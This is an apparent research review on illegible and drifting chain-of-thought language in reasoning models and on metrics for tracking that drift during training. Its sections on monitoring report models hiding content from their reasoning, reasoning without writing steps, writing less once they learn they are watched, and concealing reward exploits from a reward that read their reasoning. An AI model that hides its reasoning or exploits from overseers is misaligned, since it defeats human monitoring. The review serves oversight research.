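A token limit could separate efficient language from natural drift, which deletion can't do because the odd words help the model reason in both cases. Suppose the strange version of a solution takes 5,000 tokens and a plain version takes 8,000, and both lead to the right answer. Under a limit of 6,000 tokens, only the strange version would finish, which would be a gain in efficiency. To test for context clearing, an experimenter could replace the strange text with unrelated filler of the same length. If accuracy holds, only the length of the text mattered.

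There is also indirect evidence against two of the explanations. If models were hiding their thoughts, strange words should be most common where someone is likely to be checking. But 1a3orn points out that "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning on science questions as in ordinary text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its reasoning on alignment tests. The word is therefore about 20% more common on the science questions, where o3 has less to hide. If conflicting habits caused the strange words, training should resolve the conflicts and prevent a large increase, but o3's odd vocabulary did increase over training.

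The best example of context clearing is a trace in which an OpenAI model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and then returns to the question. 1a3orn expects less context clearing from models that can use tools, because a tool call also interrupts a repetitive line of thought. Meta's experience with CWM doesn't fit that prediction well, since gibberish increased especially on software tasks, where the model constantly runs commands.

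If the strange text comes only from natural drift, penalizing non-human language should not reduce accuracy. Such penalties do seem to reduce it somewhat, so 1a3orn doubts that drift is the full explanation. But the known loss comes largely from making a model reason in one language when it may be stronger in another, so it is little evidence of whether odd words inside English reasoning help.

The cause may also change during a run. 1a3orn suggests that a repeated word could begin as an accident, spread because it happens to clear the context, and end up as part of the reasoning.

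### Does it save tokens?

Efficiency sounds like the most natural explanation for the strange text. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers add length penalties, and clipped text looks like the result. In 2026, 1a3orn tested this explanation with DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek had trained with both a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. The model solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its solutions went on, it used fewer forms of "to be", dropped spaces after punctuation and shortened the animals' names.

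The shortened names saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are all one token. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 when 1a3orn spelled out the shortened words and changed nothing else. People shorten words because letters take time to write, but the penalty counts tokens, so the habit makes more sense as an imitation of human notes than as a response to the penalty.

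An error in the model's occasional Chinese also suggests human notes as the source. It wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The final characters, 到 and 道, sound alike, and people who type Chinese by its pronunciation easily pick the wrong one. Since the model doesn't type, it probably learned the error from text that people typed.

This is good evidence about where the abbreviations came from, but a few passages can't rule out efficiency as a reason for them. A habit that comes from human text can still spread because it is useful. The 89-token plain version also lacked the small words that the model had dropped. Adding back four one-token words, such as "is" or "the", would bring it to 93 tokens, which is longer than the shorthand. So the clipped grammar may save tokens even though the clipped names don't. Abbreviating animal names also saves little because most of them are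 already a single token. A long chemical name might take six, and any short label would then help.

A separate quick experiment measured the overall distribution of token frequencies instead of examining individual passages. In the reasoning of a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning, this distribution had about 0.7 bits less entropy than in the reasoning of its instruction-tuned counterpart, equivalent to choosing among roughly 40% fewer equally common tokens. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also had lower entropy than its ordinary answers and than text from the base model. If training packed more information into each token, entropy should be higher, because the model would spread its choices over more of the vocabulary.

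The experimenter called this weak evidence, which seems right. Answers written for users contain varied adjectives that raise entropy without adding much information. Training might remove those adjectives first and compress the reasoning later, so that entropy falls and then rises, but no public series of checkpoints was available to test this. Counting token frequencies also ignores order, so a proof that uses the same few symbols throughout has low entropy by this measure, however dense its argument is. These Qwen models also don't write like o3, so the result is evidence about compression in general and only indirectly about "marinade".

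Models could also encode extra information without shortening the text. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology pointed out that choosing among eight near-synonyms, such as a "firm", "robust" or "sound" plan, can carry three bits. 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so a model would more likely use those differences than add a private code. Researchers have found it hard to teach models to reason in hidden codes, which supports 1a3orn's view.

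### Does the reasoning affect the answer at all?

A first question is whether any of the model's reasoning matters, let alone the odd words. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding only correct answers, and measured the reasoning before and after training.

Their measure of causal importance cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once:

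CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of reasoning tokens, p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_k and p_T, each treated as the probability of a yes/no event. If the answer's probability is settled before the model starts reasoning, every term is zero.

The second measure, sufficiency, checks whether an outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, gives the same answer with and without the question. Both times, it reads the reasoning with any statement of the answer removed. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a reader can guess the right answer from reasoning that skips steps.

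For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, where the model must make a series of changes to a grid of numbers, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that no longer showed the grid after each change.

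Reasoning can determine a model's answer and still get a low score for causal importance. Suppose the reasoning raises the probability of the model's eventual answer from 5% to 95%. If the change comes at the very end, the score is about 0.49 (in nats), but if it comes a tenth of the way through, the score is only about 0.05. A model that solves a problem quickly and then checks its work would therefore get a low score.

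Yu and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem. They trained the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct-answer model scored about 5 points higher on average than the reasoning model. If the reasoning had settled the answer early, the reasoning model would have kept an advantage, so the reasoning probably helped very little on these tasks. On the other tasks, the reasoning model scored about 18 points higher.

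So rewarding correct answers can produce reasoning that has almost no effect on them, and such text can drift or pick up useless habits. But the experiment doesn't show that o3's strange words have no effect. The reasoning in it was vague, not strange, and Yu and colleagues cut off everything after a certain point instead of deleting only the odd words. Their tasks were also short puzzles that a small model could often learn to answer immediately, which is much harder to do with hard mathematics or a long software task.

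The model's reasoning at the start of training made a large difference to the final scores. Tasks that scored high at the start tended to score high at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on explanations written by o3-mini. With 64 explanations per task, causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also generally raised both, without clearly reducing accuracy.

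Other work also suggests that the link between a model's reasoning and its answer depends on how the model is trained. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning that was informative about the model's own output, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that monitorability can also improve during ordinary training with verifiable rewards, without a special reward for it.

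Jozdien has tested illegible text more directly, and Schoen reports that paraphrasing the illegible sections sometimes recovered the model's performance. That would favour natural drift over a uniquely efficient language, since the exact words did not matter as long as the meaning was kept. However, the data are disputed. Critics blamed the gibberish on the companies that hosted the models, and Schoen answered that a response from Jozdien had shown this explanation to be insufficient. The writer nostalgebraist then repeated Jozdien's experiment with R1 running on a different company's servers and found much more legible reasoning and much higher accuracy, so the original setup may have caused some of the gibberish.

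### Do meanings shift by default?

Schoen, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn argued in 2026 about what strange reasoning shows. They disagree less about the transcripts than about what would have happened if developers had trained the models differently.

Schoen holds that training on outcomes shifts the meanings of words unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen compares the reasoning to hurried notes on a phone that only their writer can follow, and doesn't argue that models invent a language from nothing or that endless repetition of "disclaim" is inevitable. The main evidence is o3's vocabulary before safety training, along with R1-Zero's poor readability and the gibberish in CWM. Some of the odd words also have a recognizable function. According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), an account of Schoen's podcast interview, OpenAI's models use "craft" for moving from private reasoning to the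 answer that the user will see.

According to nostalgebraist, o3 is the exception, and reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other model families is much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. In this view, a model's success on current tasks doesn't strongly determine how legible its reasoning is, and a model that starts from clear examples may keep reasoning legibly.

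1a3orn thinks that most of what looks like a new language is human shorthand, as in V3.2, and that a few jargon terms such as "watchers" don't amount to a new language. 1a3orn also warns against counting o3 and the GPT-5 models as separate cases, because the later models may have inherited o3's vocabulary. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained them partly on o3's reasoning.

All three conceded some points. 1a3orn suspected that the published examples were rare, perhaps one in a thousand, but withdrew this claim after seeing the word counts. nostalgebraist accepts that CWM is some evidence that training can reinforce gibberish, and that o3 might differ because OpenAI put less pressure on its reasoning than other developers did. Schoen agrees that the finished o3 is unusually degenerate and expects that measures that take few resources could prevent most of the drift.

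Almost nobody outside the companies knows which models write readable reasoning because they were trained to. Anthropic's models are an example. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic says that it rewarded the reasoning text directly until Claude 4.5, when it stopped, but that later models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. Schoen takes this to mean that no Claude model has ever been free of pressure on its reasoning text, while nostalgebraist takes it to show how far a good starting point can carry a model, and the history is consistent with both views.

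nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's position is hard to refute, because illegible reasoning counts in its favour while legible reasoning can always be put down to hidden countermeasures. This is a fair complaint about the evidence from finished models. Countermeasures don't even have a predictable effect, since OpenAI's fine-tuning on o3's reasoning made the repetition worse. And in Jozdien's measurements, R1-Zero scored 4.59 for illegibility and R1 4.30, a small difference given how much DeepSeek did to make R1 readable. But nostalgebraist distrusts the R1 figure, so it can't carry much weight on that side either.

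The evidence from o3's training checkpoints is harder to dismiss, because Schoen saw the vocabulary change before safety training began. It shows that outcome training can shift meanings in at least one family of models. We still don't know whether it usually does, and more transcripts from finished models won't settle the question. Researchers could settle it by training the same base model in two long runs, with the same outcome reward and no pressure on the text, and starting only one run from carefully cleaned reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results make it likely that the starting point would matter a good deal, although they measured usefulness and sufficiency, not vocabulary.

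### What a monitor can do with unreadable reasoning

If the strange text is an efficient language, a monitor has to learn it, and further training will probably make it denser. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so a compressed chain might reveal less even after translation. If the strange text instead comes from natural drift, the information is still there in altered words, but a dictionary made at one checkpoint may be out of date at the next.

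If the strange text is a useless by-product, the opposite danger is that people will read intentions into it. A monitor could skip it. If the text is filler that clears the context, a monitor could skip that too, but the filler would mark where the model got stuck, and what the model writes next may deserve a closer look. If the text comes from conflicting habits, the reasoning would be least readable on unusual questions, which probably include many of the situations that matter most for safety.

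Deliberate concealment would be the worst case, because then even the readable parts could mislead. A model can only do this if it can control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that this ability was low across frontier reasoning models. By November, another OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it.

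The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same ability in work it published in December. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, these tests don't show how often a model conceals anything without being asked.

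### Reasoning that the model never writes down

Much of the concern about monitoring in late 2026 is about reasoning that models never write down. A model can do part of a calculation in its internal activations and write only the result. The output then contains no strange text, and translating it would not recover the missing steps.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists models' growing ability to reason without writing out their steps as one of several trends that weaken oversight. The institute had models answer mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in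 AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Unwritten reasoning also seems to have different causes from strange text. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text better, as measured by perplexity. Some changes to the architecture help too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times. A developer could therefore keep all the written reasoning in standard English while the model writes down less and less of its reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues caution that unwritten reasoning and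 control over the text are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its steps.

A model may write less reasoning when it expects someone to read it. 凤凰网科技 reports an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

Attempts to make a model's reasoning readable can lead the model to leave information out of it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an analysis from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon of a small training run in which the reward function had access to the reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward exploits in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to exploits became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of exploits that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reward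 function had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its exploits about as often at the end as at the beginning.

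## How can drift be measured during a run?

Developers track drift with statistics computed automatically at each checkpoint, because no one can read millions of training outputs. These statistics are comparable only if the prompts and sampling settings stay the same. Training batches don't meet this condition because recipes such as *DAPO* discard questions that the model always or never solves, so the mix of questions shifts as the model improves. Having every checkpoint answer the same few hundred prompts is safer.

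### Scripts and languages

The simplest measure is

script share = text tokens in unintended scripts / all text tokens

Script share is the fraction of a solution's text tokens that are in a foreign script. For example, an English solution with 3,000 text tokens, 30 of them Chinese, has a script share of 1%. A program can tell scripts apart by their character codes and makes few mistakes if it first removes formulas and code, because otherwise it counts every α in an English proof as foreign.

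The average share of tokens in another language can be low even when many outputs mix languages. Li and colleagues found only 4.28% of QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens in the other language, although the model switched languages in 77.4% of its solutions to Chinese questions. A log should therefore also record the share of outputs with any language mixing.

Telling apart languages that share a script requires a trained detector, and detectors are much less reliable on single words than on sentences. Among the detectors tested in *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026), Google's CLD3 correctly identified the language of 97% of sentences in one benchmark but only 55% of tokens in a set of mixed-language texts. On that set, it scored 86% for Chinese and English but 32% for Indonesian and English, which share an alphabet. The paper's new detector, also called MixLID, averaged 93% after training on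 mixed text, and it labels numbers, punctuation and symbols separately.

Language detectors also make errors on code. *StRuCom* (2025), a dataset of Russian code comments, reports that the popular detector fastText often mistook Russian comments for less common languages. If many rare languages suddenly appear in the measurements of a coding run, the detector may be wrong.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses fastText to identify the language of each line, marking a line as unknown if the detector's confidence is below 0.5. It then computes the entropy of the language shares. A solution that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French scores 1.03 nats. But a model that answers German questions entirely in English scores zero, so this measure misses a complete switch.

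Their results also show why the prompts used to measure drift must stay fixed. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, mixing entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. If the questions got harder during a run, the model could appear to drift even if it never changed.

### Repetition, length and truncation

Seq-Rep-4 is the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one:

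Seq-Rep-4 = 1 − (different four-word sequences / all four-word sequences)

A 32-word passage contains 29 four-word sequences. If 9 of them are repeats, the repetition score is 9/29, or 0.31. Long solutions normally reuse phrases like "the sum of the", so scoring short windows keeps outputs of different lengths comparable. But a 32-word window can't detect a 200-word paragraph that the model keeps repeating.

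Compression catches these longer loops:

compression ratio = size of the text / size after compression

Ordinary reasoning might compress from 20,000 bytes to 8,000, a compression ratio of 2.5, while the same amount of text stuck in a loop might compress to 500 bytes, a ratio of 40. gzip searches about the last 32,000 bytes for matches, which is enough to find repeated paragraphs. A fall in the ratio also deserves attention, because gibberish without repeats compresses poorly.

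The truncation rate is the share of outputs that reach the length limit. *KDRL* (2025) plots it next to reward, length and accuracy, which is good practice because average length is misleading without it. For example, if 12 outputs average 3,000 tokens and 4 more stop at a limit of 8,000, the average is 4,250. If those four would have run to 20,000 tokens without the limit, the average would have been 7,250.

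### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy, averaged over the positions in the policy's outputs, can reveal gibberish. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva et al., 2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. In its printed examples, readable speech had an entropy between 0.07 and 0.16 nats, and gibberish had an entropy between 3.4 and 6.5 nats. Perplexity under outside language models did not separate the two.

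That result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The speech models were in a situation unlike their training, and their predictions of what came next were uncertain. A policy that has been rewarded for gibberish may assign it high probability.

Estimates of KL divergence can be noisy. Suppose the policy gives two words 50% each, while the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. The exact divergence is 0.144 nats. A program that looks only at the word the policy wrote gets a log-ratio of either +0.693 or −0.405. These average 0.144, but a small sample can produce a negative estimate, even though the true divergence is never negative. The estimator from *DeepSeekMath* is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the word divided by the policy's. It gives 0.193 or 0.095, which also average 0.144. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists a third estimator, half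 the squared log-ratio, which is biased and averages 0.161 here.

The *DeepSeekMath* estimator is never negative, but a single token can dominate the estimate. If the policy gives a word 0.1% where the reference model gives it 50%, x is 500, and one appearance of the word adds 493 nats. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) recommends computing the KL divergence exactly at each position of the sampled text by summing over all possible next tokens. This estimator is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain log-ratio.

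To measure drift over a whole run, developers also need to keep the original reference model, because the measured divergence restarts from zero whenever they replace the reference with the current model, as DeepSeek did when training R1.

### Word frequencies

Word counts can reveal habits that other measures miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. No evaluation or training metric had pointed to the habit, but a count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

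The usual unit is occurrences per million words:

rate = 1,000,000 × count / total words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared word frequencies in the output of a small Llama model before and after training that included human preferences. Both versions continued scientific abstracts. The frequency of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words, an increase of more than 8,000%. But the original model wrote only 2.3 million words, so 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences, and the percentage increase could easily have been half or double that.

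*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a formula that takes small counts into account:

δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

In this formula, y is the word's count in each set of texts, n is the total number of words in that set, α is a small constant that avoids dividing by zero, and α₀ is α times the size of the vocabulary. Dividing δ by its standard deviation gives a z-score. With a million words in each set, 30 uses against 10 gives a δ of 1.10 and a z-score of about 3. Three uses against one gives the same δ but a z-score of about 0.95.

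Even a z-score of 3 is weak evidence when a program tests every word. Among 50,000 words, about 70 would exceed it by chance. The calculation also treats each occurrence as independent, so one output that repeats "disclaim" 500 times can make the word look common. Counting the outputs that contain a word, rather than its total occurrences, avoids this.

The starting model's answers to the same prompts are a closer baseline for these counts than ordinary text, which is convenient but makes every technical term in a mathematics run look unusually frequent. Juzek and Ward's results suggest that little is lost by using the starting model as the baseline. Of the 814 words that the trained Llama model used significantly more than the original did, 813 were also more frequent in its output than in the human abstracts.

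Splitting the counts by type of prompt can help find the cause. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with those words. This is the comparison that the covariance formula requires. Someone still had to read the passages, because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

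### Legibility scores

Developers can also ask another language model to grade how readable the reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for this, with a scale from 0 (unintelligible, or entirely in a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow, and all in the question's language). The average score can be expressed as a percentage of the maximum.

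A score of 95% can mean that 5 of 100 outputs are pure gibberish and the rest are perfect, or that 20 of them each contain an occasional difficult phrase. A log should therefore include the number of outputs that received each grade.

The score also depends on the judge. Qwen3 235B got 97.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.6% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so changing the judge partway through a run could look like drift. Emmons and colleagues grade only outputs with correct answers, so that a model's confusion on hard questions doesn't lower its score. This is a drawback for measuring drift because it excludes loops that never reach an answer.

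More seriously, a capable judge may understand text that a person could not. It can work out a clipped phrase from the task description, or guess a likely meaning for a stray word. Emmons and colleagues tested their judge on reasoning they had encoded, filled with nonsense words or rewritten in the odd style of real traces, and scores fell to half the maximum or less. But these changes are easy to notice, so the test doesn't show how the judge handles subtler ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns that strong judges may be a poor guide when the intended reader is weaker.

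*CLORE* (2026) averages estimates from three judges made by different companies, which evens out their individual quirks. But all three are strong models and may be similarly good at guessing. The prompt also tells the judges to count irrelevant digressions as illegible, so readable padding makes the result worse.

Comparing a judge's labels with people's gives a rough idea of how often the judge errs. Kim and colleagues had eight people listen to 40 clips of speech. Their judge, which read transcripts, missed 4 of the 24 clips that most listeners considered gibberish and never flagged normal speech. If it missed the same share elsewhere, a measured gibberish rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 12%. For reasoning traces, the human readers should be similar to the people who will monitor the model.

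### What the numbers miss

| Measure | Drift it catches | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script share | Mixing between scripts | Spanish or German words in English text |
| Language share from a detector | Mixing within one script, complete switches | Single words and short fragments |
| Seq-Rep-4 | Short loops | Loops longer than the window |
| Compression ratio | Short and long loops | A few odd words in a long output |
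| Length and truncation rate | Extreme length | Changes in wording at the same length |
| Entropy | Near-random text, nearly fixed choices | Gibberish written with confidence |
| KL divergence | Any large change in probabilities | A rare change in a long output |
| Word and symbol frequency | Stray words, odd formatting | Familiar words with new meanings |
| Judge's legibility score | Gibberish, garbled passages | Text that the judge understands but a person would not |
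| Reading samples | All forms, including shifted meanings | Rare outputs outside the sample |

Automatic measures can all miss a word that has taken on a new meaning. Suppose a model writes "the watchers will compare both files" where it would once have written "the grader". The sentence is in English, repeats nothing and is no longer than before, and a judge would probably find it clear. If the probability of "watchers" at that point has risen from 1% to 50%, the log-ratio is 3.9 nats, which averages to 0.0008 nats per token over a 5,000-token output. A word count would help only if "watchers" became more common overall. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice such terms in o3.

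People have to read samples, ideally without knowing which checkpoint each one comes from. If 1% of outputs are strange, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Finding rarer cases requires a filter. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, a monitor flagged metagaming, which reviewers confirmed, in about 0.01% of conversations. A person reading at random would need to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a case. But a filter finds only what its designers thought to look for, so readers also need some random samples.

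### When did the drift begin?

Developers need a rule for deciding when drift began. Kim and colleagues have a well-tested one, though they designed it for speech models that failed in long conversations, not in reinforcement learning. They calculated Seq-Rep-4 over 32-word windows, moving forward 16 words at a time, and marked the start of repetition at the first of two consecutive windows that scored at least 0.30. In a training run, developers could use checkpoints instead of windows.

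Raising an alarm only after a measure crosses its threshold at two consecutive checkpoints prevents many false alarms. If the measure crosses by chance at 5% of checkpoints, a run with 200 checkpoints will have about 10 false alarms under a single-crossing rule. Requiring two consecutive crossings reduces this to about 0.5 on average, assuming the errors are independent.

The threshold still affects the result. In 20 long conversations, the rule flagged the speech model Moshi 17 times with a threshold of 0.20, 14 times with 0.30 and 11 times with 0.40. A strict rule can also miss a failure that quickly turns into another. When Kim and colleagues required three consecutive minutes of gibberish instead of one, the number of BayLing-Duplex conversations flagged dropped from 36 of 40 to 3, because the model often fell silent right after its first gibberish.

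Gradual drift has no natural starting point. *Logic-RL* tracked several words over 1,800 training steps and found steady changes without sudden jumps. At the pace in the earlier example, a quirk takes about 70 steps to spread from 1% of outputs to 2%, and about 240 to reach 10%. Either point could count as the onset. Some habits appear more abruptly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more after step 8,000. If "wait" is counted per response, part of the increase could be due to responses getting longer after the length limit changed at step 8,200.

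### Reading an invented log

The following log is invented. At each checkpoint, the model answers the same 500 mathematics questions in English, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or truncated answer scores 0.

| Step | Average reward | Truncated | Non-Latin tokens | Average length | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2% | 0.02% | 2,100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 3% | 0.03% | 2,600 | 0.008 |
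| 400 | 0.55 | 4% | 0.20% | 3,200 | 0.015 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 9% | 0.60% | 4,100 | 0.024 |
| 800 | 0.62 | 14% | 0.90% | 4,900 | 0.031 |

The model is earning more reward, and chance can't explain the whole rise. With 500 answers, the standard error of each average is about 0.02, so the last increase, from 0.60 to 0.62, could be noise. With 36 answers, the standard error would be about 0.08. Verma describes an evaluation of that size whose ranking changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

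The log doesn't show how well the model would do without the length limit. At step 800, accuracy would be 62% if every truncated answer would have been wrong, and 76% if every one would have been right. The log also doesn't show that the checker is accurate, which would take independent grading to establish.

Suppose the onset rule requires two consecutive checkpoints above 0.1% for non-Latin tokens and above 5% for truncation. The rise in non-Latin tokens then begins at step 400 and the rise in truncation at step 600. This order doesn't establish that mixing languages caused the longer outputs, because it depends on the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5% for non-Latin tokens, both would begin at step 600.

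KL divergence per token roughly quadruples between steps 200 and 800. KL divergence per response rises more, about sevenfold from 21 to 152 nats, because the responses also get longer. Neither measure distinguishes a shift toward non-Latin text from an improvement in mathematics.

Developers can check which outputs contain the non-Latin tokens. At step 800 there are about 22,000 of them. Suppose 20,000 are in the 70 truncated outputs, where they make up 3.6% of the text, compared with 0.11% in the finished outputs. Most of the non-Latin text would then be in outputs that earned no reward, so it could not have produced the reward on these questions. It might be a symptom of the model getting stuck. The finished outputs would still contain more non-Latin text than at the start of the run, and whether it helps there can't be determined from the log. To test that, the developers could block non-Latin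 tokens while the model answers the same questions again, and see whether accuracy falls.

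## What keeps the text stable, and what does it cost?

The KL penalty limits drift most directly, but over a long run it can also stop the model from improving. At first the policy and the reference model agree, so the penalty has no effect. As they diverge, its effect on the updates grows, until it can cancel most of the reward's effect. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes updates shrinking for this reason in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's setting.

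### Resetting the reference model

NVIDIA's solution, part of a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), was a hard reset. This replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages of past updates.

Training consisted of eight runs in sequence. Scores became unstable late in the first run, and when NVIDIA extended it, results on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Scores rose again in the second run, which started with a reset and no other change in the setup. This is the best evidence that resets help, although it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference model from that of the new optimizer state. In several later runs, NVIDIA also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples.

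The final model scored 14.7 points higher than the starting model on mathematics, 13.9 higher on coding and 54.8 higher on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the required tags.

NVIDIA mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps" but doesn't give a count for each run. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 500 hours, so even 100,000 steps would leave only 18 seconds for each. R1-Zero, a much larger model, took about 69 seconds per step on 512 GPUs. NVIDIA may therefore be counting smaller units than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek's schedule is clearer. It calls for a replacement every 400 steps, which makes 25 replacements before the last stretch of R1-Zero's run.

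Each reset also permits further drift from the original model. In theory, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

policy ∝ reference × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a policy chooses between two outputs that earn rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1, a large value that keeps the numbers simple. The odds of the rewarded output can grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so a probability that starts at 1% settles at 2.7%. After the reference model is reset, the odds can grow by the same factor again, and after eight stretches the probability is 97%. The divergence from the latest reference model never exceeds 0.12 nats, but the divergence from the original model reaches 4.3 nats. In general, k stretches that each run until the reward and the penalty balance allow as much change as a single stretch with β divided by k.

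In this example, the policy shifts toward the rewarded output, as developers want. Equally rewarded outputs also keep their original proportions however many resets there are, as in Dymetman's analysis. Real training is noisier, so the policy also undergoes accidental changes. A reset copies these into the new reference model, and the penalty then discourages undoing them.

Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. NVIDIA argues that it helps when the starting model already writes coherent reasoning, and that the case for dropping it applies mainly to models that have only been pretrained. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning models, drops the penalty for much the same reasons as *DAPO*.

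### Training on readable examples

Supervised training can give a model a readable style before reinforcement learning begins. For R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and fine-tuned the base model on them. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the company sampled new solutions, filtered them and fine-tuned again.

*Magistral* tests whether such examples hold a model back, as DeepSeek had suspected when it trained R1-Zero without them. A 24-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone, 65.4% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 70.7% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so starting from examples didn't prevent further progress on mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning alone scored slightly higher than the combination, 68.8% to 68.2%.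 The larger model had itself learned by reinforcement learning, so the test provides little evidence about examples written by people.

Microsoft also used supervised training to restart collapsed runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token, that had seen no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning and was trained for thousands of steps. Returning to a checkpoint from before a collapse often failed, because the cause of the instability could be in the weights many steps before scores fell.

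Microsoft collected about a million successful reasoning traces from its reinforcement-learning run. It then took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it to imitate those traces, a method it calls self-distillation. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone. Using many more than a million brought little benefit and risked making the outputs less varied.

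Self-distillation replaces the damaged weights, but the new model picks up any wording habits that are common in the traces. Filtering can remove some of these habits. When Microsoft AI later merged its specialist models, it only lightly filtered the STEM and coding models' traces for degenerate reasoning. The excerpts it published from strong checkpoints are mathematics in ordinary English. In one, the model finds four candidate values, rejects one that breaks a condition and correctly answers 240. A weaker checkpoint had guessed and answered 704. Microsoft chose these excerpts to show better reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how readable the average trace was.

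### Language consistency rewards

DeepSeek's language consistency reward for R1 is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

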